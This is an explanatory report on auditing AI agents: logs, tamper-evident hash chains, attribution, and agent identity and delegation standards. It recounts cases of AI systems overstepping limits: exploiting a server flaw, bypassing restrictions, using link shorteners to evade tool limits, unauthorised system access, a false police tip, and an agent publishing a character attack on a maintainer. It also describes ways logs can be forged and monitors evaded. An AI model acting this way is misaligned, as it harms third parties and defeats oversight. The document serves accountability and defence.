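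The shop requires a member of staff to approve the exact text of the email. Entry 6 contains the status "approved" but not the approver's name or the approved text. The approval might have come from a person or from a timer that releases waiting emails after 90 seconds. It might also have applied to the blocked version.

For cases like this, Nian and colleagues add a third possible result, ⊥, which means that the log cannot decide whether the agent complied. They state the general rule as follows. Let π be a policy that a program can check, let F be the set of fields needed to check it, and let L be the log. If any field in F is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, then:

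π(L) = ⊥

The proof takes only a few lines, because a program that needs every field in F cannot finish if one is missing. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep, but it matters in practice because it shows that logging more events in the same format does not help. The approver's name is missing from entry 6 because the harness has no field for it, so the shop cannot show that any email the agent has sent under the rule complied with it.

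Undecidable here means undecidable from the log alone. The auditor could still question the staff or check who was logged in at 10:04, but neither would be as reliable as a name recorded at the time. Some policies can be met in more than one way. If the rule allowed an email when the recipient was the customer concerned *or* a member of staff had approved it, the recipient's address would often be enough to show compliance, and the approver's name should not count as a required field in those cases.

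The method covers only rules that a program can check. A rule such as "The agent must not reveal anything that could identify a customer" requires a judgement about meaning, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

Agent logs often have missing fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agents' logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General-purpose rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs did not show that someone had approved the risky actions.

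An approval also needs an identifier and a count of how many times the agent has used it. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries or restarts after a crash can carry out one approved action several times. If the mail server had timed out at 10:04, the agent might have sent Ben's address twice under one approval, and both emails would have looked authorised.

### Linking the email to its cause

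To attribute an action, an auditor needs a record of every step that led to it, but most logs record only the last step. Entry 2 does not show whether the model swapped the digits in the order number or passed the correct number to a skill that swapped them. There are more steps to record when agents work together. One agent might hand a task to a second, which picks a skill, which calls an outside service. An auditor who saw only a log of the service call would blame the second agent, even if the first had given it the wrong instructions.

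Reconstructing the chain afterwards is difficult. Shah and Kathrotia report that, on a benchmark of failures by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. They recommend that the harness label each piece of incoming text with its source and how far to trust it, and keep the label attached when the agent summarises the text or saves it to memory. An auditor could then trace a bad email back to a web page the agent read a month earlier.

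The harness has to write these source labels itself. If it accepts labels found inside the text, a customer can forge one by typing "source: order database" into an email. In the replay study, adding one such line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that requested it fixed this.

Even a complete chain may end at a chat account or an email address, and connecting that to a person is a separate problem.

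### Protecting the log from changes

If the shop faces a fine, someone there has a reason to add a name to entry 6. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such changes on four levels. The last column of the table gives the main weakness remaining at each level.

| Level | Protection | Who could still change the log unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Entries are ordinary editable data | Anyone who can write to the file |
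| 1: append-only | The storage system refuses to delete or reorder entries | Anyone who can get around the storage system |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry's hash depends on all earlier entries | Anyone who can replace the whole log |
| 3: signed | A digital signature covers entries or batches of entries | Anyone who holds the signing key |

The chain uses hashes, the short codes that an auditor can also use to check a file of model weights. Each entry's hash is:

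h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1))

H is the hash function, e_i is the entry, and h_(i−1) is the hash of the entry before it. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. If someone changes entry 6 from "approved" to "approved by Carla", its hash no longer matches the one on file. If the forger replaces that hash, the hash of entry 7 no longer matches, because the harness calculated it from the old value. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from entry 6 to the end of the log.

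The hash function is public and a computer can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds, so a chain by itself catches a careless edit but not a forger who rebuilds it. Digital signatures make forgery harder, because creating one requires a private key, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. An agent or a hacker without the private key could not produce a convincing replacement log.

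The operator of a self-hosted agent usually controls both the log and the signing key. The shop could edit entry 6, rebuild the chain and sign it again, and every check would pass. A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed this version, although Nian and colleagues describe the signed level as letting outsiders verify a log without relying on the original system. Shah and Kathrotia exclude an operator who rewrites the log from the threats their design addresses, but that is the main threat for an auditor investigating the operator.

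The solution is to deposit a hash with someone the operator does not control. Suppose the shop's harness sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, and at 11:00 it sends the hash of entry 7. If the shop later changes any of the seven entries, the rebuilt chain will end in a hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy. The auditor's copy also reveals whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log. The chain alone can't reveal this, because removing the last entry leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The shop could still have falsified the log between 10:04 and 11:00, so sending hashes more often gives better protection. Signing an old log today cannot show that nobody changed it before the signature.

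Shah and Kathrotia describe the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can record its hashes on a public ledger. In its developers' tests on artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, as well as attempts to keep two versions of the history. Only two of the approaches to overseeing agents that Nian and colleagues surveyed had tamper-evident records of any kind.

### Actions that never reach the log

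Even a perfect chain protects only the entries that the harness wrote, so it can omit the most important event. If one of the agent's skills contains a script that sends email directly, the harness may log that the script ran but nothing about the email. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, they found a skill whose instructions downloaded a program from the internet and ran it immediately. No protected record covers what such a program does. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels as an open problem in their design.

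One approach is to build an agent that cannot act without being logged. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which agents can only propose changes. A central program accepts or refuses each proposal and writes exactly one entry to an append-only ledger, including the reason for any refusal. Sterling proves that every decision appears in the ledger, but only for an idealised version of the system, and relies on the harness to record outside signals faithfully. The proof would not cover an agent like OpenClaw that can run any command on its host machine.

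For such agents, a record made by someone else is a better check. The shop's email provider keeps its own list of sent messages, and the shop's bank keeps a list of refunds. By comparing the provider's list with the agent's log, an auditor can find emails missing from the log, which no hash could reveal. IMDA recommends routing all of the agent's outgoing connections through a separate program that the agent cannot alter. That program can block forbidden destinations and keep a second record of what the agent contacted.

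### How far the available tools get

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools that members of the group developed. Each result concerns a different stage of an audit.

Agent Audit examines an agent's code for security flaws without running it. It produced 617 findings in six open-source projects and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. These findings are only indirect evidence of auditability. A project that lets unchecked text reach its tools probably keeps weak records too, but the scan did not measure whether anyone could reconstruct a run from those records.

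The number of findings is also a poor measure of the number of real flaws. In a separate scan of OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its plugins wide powers. All six projects were open source, so the result may not apply to commercial agents.

While the agent is running, Aegis intercepts each tool call, scans the arguments for signs of danger and checks them against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve, and adds the decision to a signed hash chain. In Anna's case, it could have recorded the full text of both emails and the decision on each.

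Keeping a protected log added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model call usually takes between one and 30 seconds, so customers would not notice the difference. Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep such a log.

The evidence on blocking attacks is weaker. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a set its developers assembled. With no failures in 48 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and that limit applies only to attacks of the same kind. Aegis also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a shop whose agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day would get about 12 false alarms daily. Aegis records the immediate caller but only part of the chain behind it.

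The third tool, implicit execution tracing, is for when the log is gone and only the text survives. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the right records can later use these patterns to identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent.

When the researchers removed all information identifying the agents, the tool's attribution score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. If the score counts simple choices among the agents, the tool did about as well as guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four agents, 20% with five and 17% with six. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure may be stricter, for instance by also requiring the right boundaries between passages, in which case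 guessing would do much worse. Until it is clear what the score measures, an auditor should not use a result of this kind to blame a particular agent.

Implicit tracing would not have helped with Ben's complaint, because one agent wrote the whole email. The method identifies which agent wrote a text but cannot recover a database query or check a rule. It also requires control over how the model picks its words, which an operator who rents the model normally lacks.

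Nian and colleagues have not yet used the tools together to audit a single deployed agent from complaint to verdict. Their results suggest that good logging is practical, but do not show that it would settle a real dispute.

### What standard traces leave out

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry to record what their software does. It is an open standard that lets monitoring products read one another's data. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a database query. Spans from the same run share an identifier, so an engineer can see which operation led to which. The project's conventions for AI systems specify what a span should contain.

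According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans supply times, the roles of the components and identifiers for tool calls. An engineer can use them to find out why a reply was slow or which tool returned an error. Shah and Kathrotia list several things the spans omit that an auditor would need:

- where each piece of text in the prompt came from, how far the agent should trust it, and how sensitive it is;
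- which rules disappeared when the harness shortened a long conversation;
- which earlier notes the agent merged into a memory;
- how many times the agent used an approval;
- whether the model's server still held discarded text after the harness undid a step.

A server often keeps its calculations for earlier text to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which calculations left over from a cancelled step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the prompt. An auditor could therefore rerun the exact prompt on a fresh server and never reproduce the failure.

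They also built a logging system that records these details and tested it on 240 runs, half of which contained a fault they had planted. The table gives the results.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs wrongly flagged, of 120 | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 28 | 42 | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Full records | 118 | 0 | 98.3% |

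The comparison favours their system because they chose six kinds of fault that its fields were designed to capture, so it does not show that the system would find 98% of faults in a real shop. Removing fields one group at a time gave a more informative result. Without the records of where text came from, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%, the largest drop from removing any group.

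Operators can keep their existing tools, because a harness can add the missing fields to ordinary spans. The extra logging took 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per entry in the tests, and entries averaged 524 bytes. Some checks are slower, such as using another model to see whether a summary has dropped a rule.

### Where OpenClaw keeps its records

A shop that runs OpenClaw with its default settings could lose part of the evidence before Ben complains. The log is kept in a temporary folder that is cleared on restart. Even without a restart, the software deletes dated log files after 24 hours, according to OpenClaw's documentation. IMDA recommends moving the log to a permanent folder. The automatic deletion may still apply there, so an operator who moves the log should also copy the files elsewhere.

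OpenClaw stores each session's transcript in a database, separate from the log file, so Anna's message and the agent's reply could survive after the log is gone. The log records the supplier and model used for each call, which would reveal a switch to a backup model. It does not normally include the full prompt, and a debugging option adds only a shortened copy with sensitive values removed. An auditor who wants to rerun the agent on exactly the same input may therefore find no complete copy of it.

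OpenClaw can also export data to OpenTelemetry if the operator sets this up. By default, the exported data for a model call includes the call's duration and the sizes of the request and response, but not their contents. An auditor could use it to establish that the agent made a call at 10:02 and how long it lasted, but not that the answer included Ben's address.

OpenClaw's agent inherits its user's access to the computer, so a hijacked agent might be able to alter its own log. IMDA recommends putting logging, and the controls that stop the agent, in a separate part of the system that the agent cannot reach or change.

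### Records that nobody reads

A good log is of little use until someone looks at it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled it in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

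CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police had not known about it until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

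Anthropic could quote the tip and the model's instructions months later, so it had kept the essential records, but detection failed. Nian and colleagues measure the time from a breach until someone could establish it from the log. An operator also needs to measure the time until someone actually does.

An automatic check against the written rules might have passed the run. The instructions, as Bot Mutiny reported them, barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal details or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

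Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several kinds of unintended action. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. Link shortening would also make a log less informative, because if the harness saves only the address the agent requested, the log will show the link-shortening service and not the site the agent reached. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

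An earlier case shows how hard it is to search large numbers of records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company noticed them in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January, about seven months earlier.

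Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, though both stages could have missed something, and the second relied on a model from the same family as those under investigation.

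A shop has far less to read but also fewer people to read it. Checking a random 5% of emails would give it only a one-in-20 chance of catching the email to Anna. It would do better to have the harness alert someone to particular events, such as the agent resending a blocked email within a minute or sending one customer a message that contains another customer's address. It can use the random sample to look for problems that no alert covers.

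### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The full log of Anna's case contains Ben's address, so the shop has made another copy of the information it should have protected. Logs from a year of customer emails would be valuable to a thief. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR also require organisations to limit the personal data they keep. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

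The shop can reduce the problem by storing the log of events separately from their contents. The log holds the time, the tool, the field names and a hash of the email, while the email sits in an encrypted store that few people can open. When the shop deletes the email after some months, the hash stays in the log and the chain remains valid. If Ben later produces a copy, the auditor can check whether it matches the email the agent sent.

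An ordinary hash does not hide short or predictable information. Someone who obtained the log could hash every address in a town until one matched. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without the secret key. They also advise keeping any conversation that contributed to the agent's memory for as long as that memory exists, because an auditor may need it to explain a much later action. Under this advice, an operator who wants to delete the conversation should delete the memory too.

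A hash can confirm that a text is genuine but cannot recreate it, so once every copy is deleted, nobody can find out why the agent wrote it. How long to keep records should depend on how long complaints take to arrive. The Philadelphia tip came to light after 81 days, long after a 24-hour log would have been deleted. A shop might keep the contents for six months and the list of events for two years, unless the law requires something different.

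### A minimum record for a small operator

The table sets out what a shop could reasonably record about each run.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A time and a sequence number for every entry | The order of events, and whether any are missing |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and result, including failed and blocked calls | What the agent did |
| The start and end of each retry, approval, handoff, change of model and shortening of the conversation | The context of the action |
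| The name of each approver, a hash of the text they approved, and how often the agent used the approval | Whether the agent followed the rules |
| The account that started the run, and the agent, skill or tool behind each call | Which component caused the action |
| The exact prompt, the model identifier that the supplier returned, and the versions of the harness, skills and memory files | Whether an auditor can rerun the task |
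| The hash of the previous entry | Whether someone has changed the log |

The shop should write these entries from the harness, store them under an account the agent cannot use, and send the latest hash to someone outside the shop every hour. If the agent handles 300 emails a day and each email produces ten entries of about 524 bytes, the list of events will take less than 600 megabytes a year. The prompts and emails will need more space, and screenshots much more.

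A named person should receive the alerts. That person can test the log before anyone complains by picking an email from two months ago and trying to fill in the five parts of the verdict without asking a colleague. If the approver's name is missing, the shop can add the field that afternoon, but it can't recover the names for emails it has already sent.

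## Tracing an agent to the person who runs it

An outsider can't get an agent's log, however complete, without knowing whom to ask for it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack on his character on its own blog, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts by Shambaugh on The Shamblog, describes what followed. He could read everything the agent had posted, but he did not know who was running it.

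### The search for MJ Rathbun's operator

Shambaugh asked his readers for forensic help, and one of them showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh treats the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

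Shambaugh also asked anyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To prove that it was, the owner had to send him a unique key privately and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the person controlled the account without revealing their name, and Shambaugh said they could stay anonymous.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In an account reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator switched between models from several suppliers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

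The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of their messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "respond how you want". After the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right. None of this was an order to attack anyone, and The Shamblog found no sign of the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safety training.

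Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### What would have settled who wrote the attack

Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations, set out below with some of his reasons.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it |
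|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The speed and style of the posts, the agent's later apology, and a SOUL.md that suits the behaviour |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it and approved it | 20% | An unverifiable account, a half-hearted apology, and the chance to send messages throughout the 59 hours |
| A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent | 5% | No attack of this type had happened before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

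The activity record is strong evidence against the last explanation, a human author, because few people can work for 59 hours without a break. It is much weaker evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack, since an agent following orders would also have worked through the night. Even if the record completely ruled out a human author, the probability that the agent acted alone would rise only from 75% to about 79% (75 ÷ 95).

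The session transcripts would have been more useful, because they should include every message the operator sent. But they were on the operator's machine, so the operator could have edited them before handing them over, or destroyed them by deleting the virtual machine. Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub's.

A model supplier could have provided an independent check. Any order from the operator would probably have been in the prompt given to the model that wrote the attack, or in an earlier prompt, and the supplier may have kept copies. To get them, an investigator would have had to know which supplier's model was in use at that hour, and only the operator knew that.

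A dated history of SOUL.md would have shown whether the operator wrote a combative file or the agent made it combative through its own edits. Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers both possibilities. The operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared. The agent also published a copy, but it lacked the last several lines, and neither copy showed when the text had changed.

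The agent's own statements did little to identify its operator. In one GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had told it after the incident to stop wasting effort on arguments. It also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

### Seventeen thousand events and no name

A victim with much better records can have the same problem. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI to reconstruct the timeline within hours. The agent's harness looked like one made for security research. Hugging Face could not identify the model, or even tell whether it was open-weight or a supplier's model that someone had tricked into helping.

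Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities internally, and its security team had noticed the unusual activity on its side.

Hugging Face's log covered what the agent did to its systems, but the records linking the agent to OpenAI were OpenAI's own. Thousands more log entries of the same kind might not have revealed that link. The outside specialists and police whom Hugging Face had called in could perhaps have traced the agent eventually, but the public learned its source because OpenAI investigated itself and was willing to announce the result.

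OpenAI was both the operator and the model supplier, and it had a security team to investigate. Its later review also found that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners, who might not otherwise have found out. Someone who runs an agent at home may never notice that it has harmed anyone, and may prefer to say nothing if they do notice.

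### Giving each agent an identifier

Researchers have proposed several ways to make agents traceable before anything goes wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy or even one conversation. It compares these identifiers to aircraft registration numbers, which let an investigator determine which particular Boeing 747 crashed.

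Anyone dealing with the agent could use its identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications, whom to investigate after an incident, and whom to contact to shut it down. Shambaugh could have used that contact on the first day. The name "OpenClaw" did not identify a contact, because it refers to software that anyone can install.

What counts as one agent is not always obvious. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that existing identity systems have often been vague about the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. An agent may also create a second agent to do part of a task. If the second agent sends a harmful email, its identifier has to link back to the first agent. Otherwise, an investigator can trace the email only to a program that may have run for only ten seconds.

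An identifier's reliability also depends on who issues it. A vendor that hosts agents can assign each a number and record which customer it belongs to. The operator of a self-hosted agent would have to register it voluntarily and could enter false details unless somebody checked them.

### Tying an agent to a person with a delegation token

Many people give an agent their own password. The website then records the agent's actions as the user's, and may be unable to tell the two apart. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that sharing credentials this way creates gaps in accountability. For example, a customer can blame the agent for an order they placed themselves, and the shop cannot prove otherwise.

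*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate digital tokens instead. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". A user token from the person's login provider identifies the person, and an agent token describes the agent. The person then issues a delegation token that links the other two and specifies what the agent may do and for how long.

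MJ Rathbun's operator could have issued a token that let the agent propose code changes and reply to comments for one month. The agent would have presented the token to GitHub with each request, and GitHub would have checked its signatures, expiry date and permitted actions before allowing the request. A request to publish a blog post would have failed. If Shambaugh had complained about a comment, GitHub could have traced the token to the login provider and then to an account holder.

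The token proves only that somebody with access to that account authorised the agent to do certain kinds of things, not that the person approved a particular comment. Asking for approval each time would produce better evidence at first, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. The login provider may also know only the account holder's email address.

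Tokens can be stolen too. Anyone who holds a copy of a bearer token, the most common kind, can use it. NIST notes that agents' tokens are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces the risk by tying each token to a private key, so a thief would need both. It may protect an OpenClaw agent less if the agent runs without a sandbox, because a malicious skill might be able to read the key from the same disk.

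### Following one signed request

Signatures on web requests can show a website which organisation an agent comes from. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, defined how these signatures work in RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures* (2024). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a newer draft by Meunier and Major (2026), adapts the standard for bots and agents.

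Suppose a customer asks a vendor-hosted shopping agent whether the shop has a blue lamp in stock. The vendor's domain is agents.example and the shop's is shop.example. A signed request would work as follows:

1. Before the agent visits any website, the vendor creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on agents.example.
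2. When the customer asks about the lamp, the harness prepares a request for the shop's page. It adds a line called Signature-Agent, which gives agents.example as the place to find the public key.
3. The harness writes a short text containing the parts of the request that the signature will cover, here the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent line. The text also includes the time, an expiry time one minute later, the identifier of the key, and a random number that the harness will never use again.
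4. The harness signs this text with the private key. It attaches the signature to the request, along with a list of what the signature covers.
5. The shop's server fetches the public key from the vendor's directory, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a covered part or redirected the request to another site.

An earlier IETF draft defines the Signature-Agent line and the directory's format and standard address. The shop can save each directory for a while instead of fetching it for every visit.

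The table shows what the shop learns if the signature is valid.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did someone with the vendor's private key sign this for the shop's site? | Yes |
| Has anyone changed which page the agent asked for? | Unknown in this example, because the signature covers only the domain |
| Is this the original request or a copy that someone has resent? | Unknown, unless the shop remembers the random numbers it has already seen |
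| Which customer was the agent working for? | Unknown, though the vendor may know |
| Which model chose the action? | Unknown |
| Did the customer approve the action? | Unknown |
| Will the agent behave well? | Unknown |

A signer can close the gap in the second row by signing the full address, and can also sign a hash of any content it sends. Resent copies are harder to handle at scale, because a large site would have to remember millions of random numbers. Slides from an IETF meeting in November 2025 still listed this as an open question.

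Reyzelman (2026) addresses the last row in *Intent, Not Identity*, arguing that identity systems for agents can reveal who is making a request but not whether to allow it. Knowing who made the request is still very useful to an auditor who arrives after the harm. If the shopping agent placed a fraudulent order, the shop could take the signed request to the vendor and ask which customer's agent had sent it at that moment.

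Self-hosted agents are different because the operator can create the keys and register the domain. The signature may then show only that two requests came from someone with the same key. Signed requests would hardly have made MJ Rathbun easier to trace. GitHub already required the agent to log in, so everyone knew which account had acted, but the account was not linked to a person.

### How many agents identify themselves

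Few agents use any of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer and colleagues recorded how its 30 agents identified themselves as of 31 December 2025. Some agents appear in more than one row below, so the rows add up to more than 30.

| How the agent identifies itself | Agents, of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No documented disclosure by default that it is an AI | 21 | 70% |
| Stable identifiers that the developer has published | 7 | 23% |
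| Imitates an ordinary browser | 6 | 20% |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 | 3% |

Most published identifiers are either user-agent strings or ranges of internet addresses. A user-agent string is a label that a program sends with each request to identify itself, and any other program can copy it. Addresses are harder to fake, so a website can check whether a visitor with a vendor's label is also using one of the vendor's addresses. Neither identifier shows which customer the agent was serving.

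An agent that identifies itself as a browser may be trying to get past sites that block bots, or it may be working inside its user's own browser, which sends its usual label. In both cases the site's records will look as if a person had visited, and an investigator may never realise that an agent was involved.

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI hosts, was the only agent that signed its requests. Anyone can add signatures to a self-hosted agent, and the IETF slides list public implementations in five programming languages. Few operators have a reason to sign requests until websites treat signed requests better than unsigned ones.

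Companies that sell to businesses have moved faster. In October 2025 Visa announced a protocol that uses signed requests to help shops recognise agents buying on a customer's behalf, and Amazon began offering signatures in a browser tool for agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced a platform in September 2026 with controls on an agent's identity and authority. The technology is available, but these products don't show how much of the web's agent traffic carries a signature.

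### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The IETF's working group on bot authentication adopted the draft by Meunier and Major on 1 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change considerably before it becomes a standard. RFC 9421, which is finished, gives developers a stable way to make signatures, but the rules for how agents should use them are not final.

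A related draft from May, published through the IETF (2026), describes a "Signature Agent Card" on which an agent's operator can state its identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. The card resembles the identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed, but the operator fills it in and could lie. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Sheffer, 2026), another draft, uses signatures between pieces of software that call one another.

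Agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan. The meeting included a "birds of a feather" session on tracing what agents do and on whose authority. The IETF uses these sessions to discuss a topic before deciding whether to set up a working group, so a common method for following responsibility through a chain of agents is probably still some way off.

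NIST is at an even earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. In the proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to bind an agent's identity to a human's and how to stop people from denying that they had authorised an action.

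It drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration as planned in November. According to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre is still soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI"). The project will eventually produce a voluntary guide for companies.

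Organisations partly agree on what the guide should contain. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed comments that organisations sent to NIST on the security of agents. Okta, Cloudflare, the OpenID Foundation and others wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with limited permissions that could be revoked at machine speed. They broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were a good foundation but did not fully cover agents.

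But the project would not have helped Shambaugh. Booth and colleagues limit it at first to agents inside businesses, which can control both the agents and the systems those agents use. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though a later phase may cover agents that individuals run. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder to identify and that agents running on a person's own machine are difficult to keep in a central register. Work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, on binding agents to their users is also at an early stage.

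In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### The case for anonymous operators

An operator can have good reasons to remain unknown. Flanagan gives examples of people who use an agent to cope with a disability on the web, manage an illness, or look for new work without their current clients finding out. An agent's instructions can reveal even more about a person than their browsing history. A list of airline websites suggests that someone is planning a trip, but the instructions might also reveal that they have a medical condition, little money and a job interview they are hiding from their employer.

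A permanent identifier would make this worse if several companies could use it to combine their records. The pharmacy, the bank and the job site might each learn only what they need, but a data broker that bought all three sets of records could combine them into one profile of the person. Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The shop could let any agent with a valid code for an order change that order's delivery date.

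There is also a long tradition of protecting anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because authors may fear retaliation. Someone who uses an agent to publish criticism of a government has the same fear, and a public register of operators would give that government a list of names.

Shambaugh argues that people behave better when misconduct can damage their reputation. Within a week of the attack, Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about it containing quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, the site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Nobody could put similar pressure on the operator of MJ Rathbun. On The Shamblog, he therefore calls for rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable.

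The scale at which agents can operate strengthens his argument. An anonymous pamphleteer has to write each leaflet, but one operator could run a hundred agents that each research and attack a different person overnight. Protecting that operator's privacy would then leave a hundred people without a remedy.

A lasting pseudonym would partly protect both the operator and the people who deal with the agent. If an agent always signs with the same key, other people can judge it by its record and block it, even if they never learn who runs it. But an operator with a bad record can start again with a new key. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that when new names are free, communities have to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. Charging for a new name would reduce the problem but also exclude people who cannot pay.

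### Holding the name in escrow

Another compromise is to keep the operator's name with a third party that may disclose it only under certain conditions. *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1998) describes a method for this. A person gives a service a piece of encrypted information instead of a name. The service cannot read it, but can check mathematically that a designated authority could use it to identify the person. The authority takes no part in everyday transactions, so it does not learn which services the person uses.

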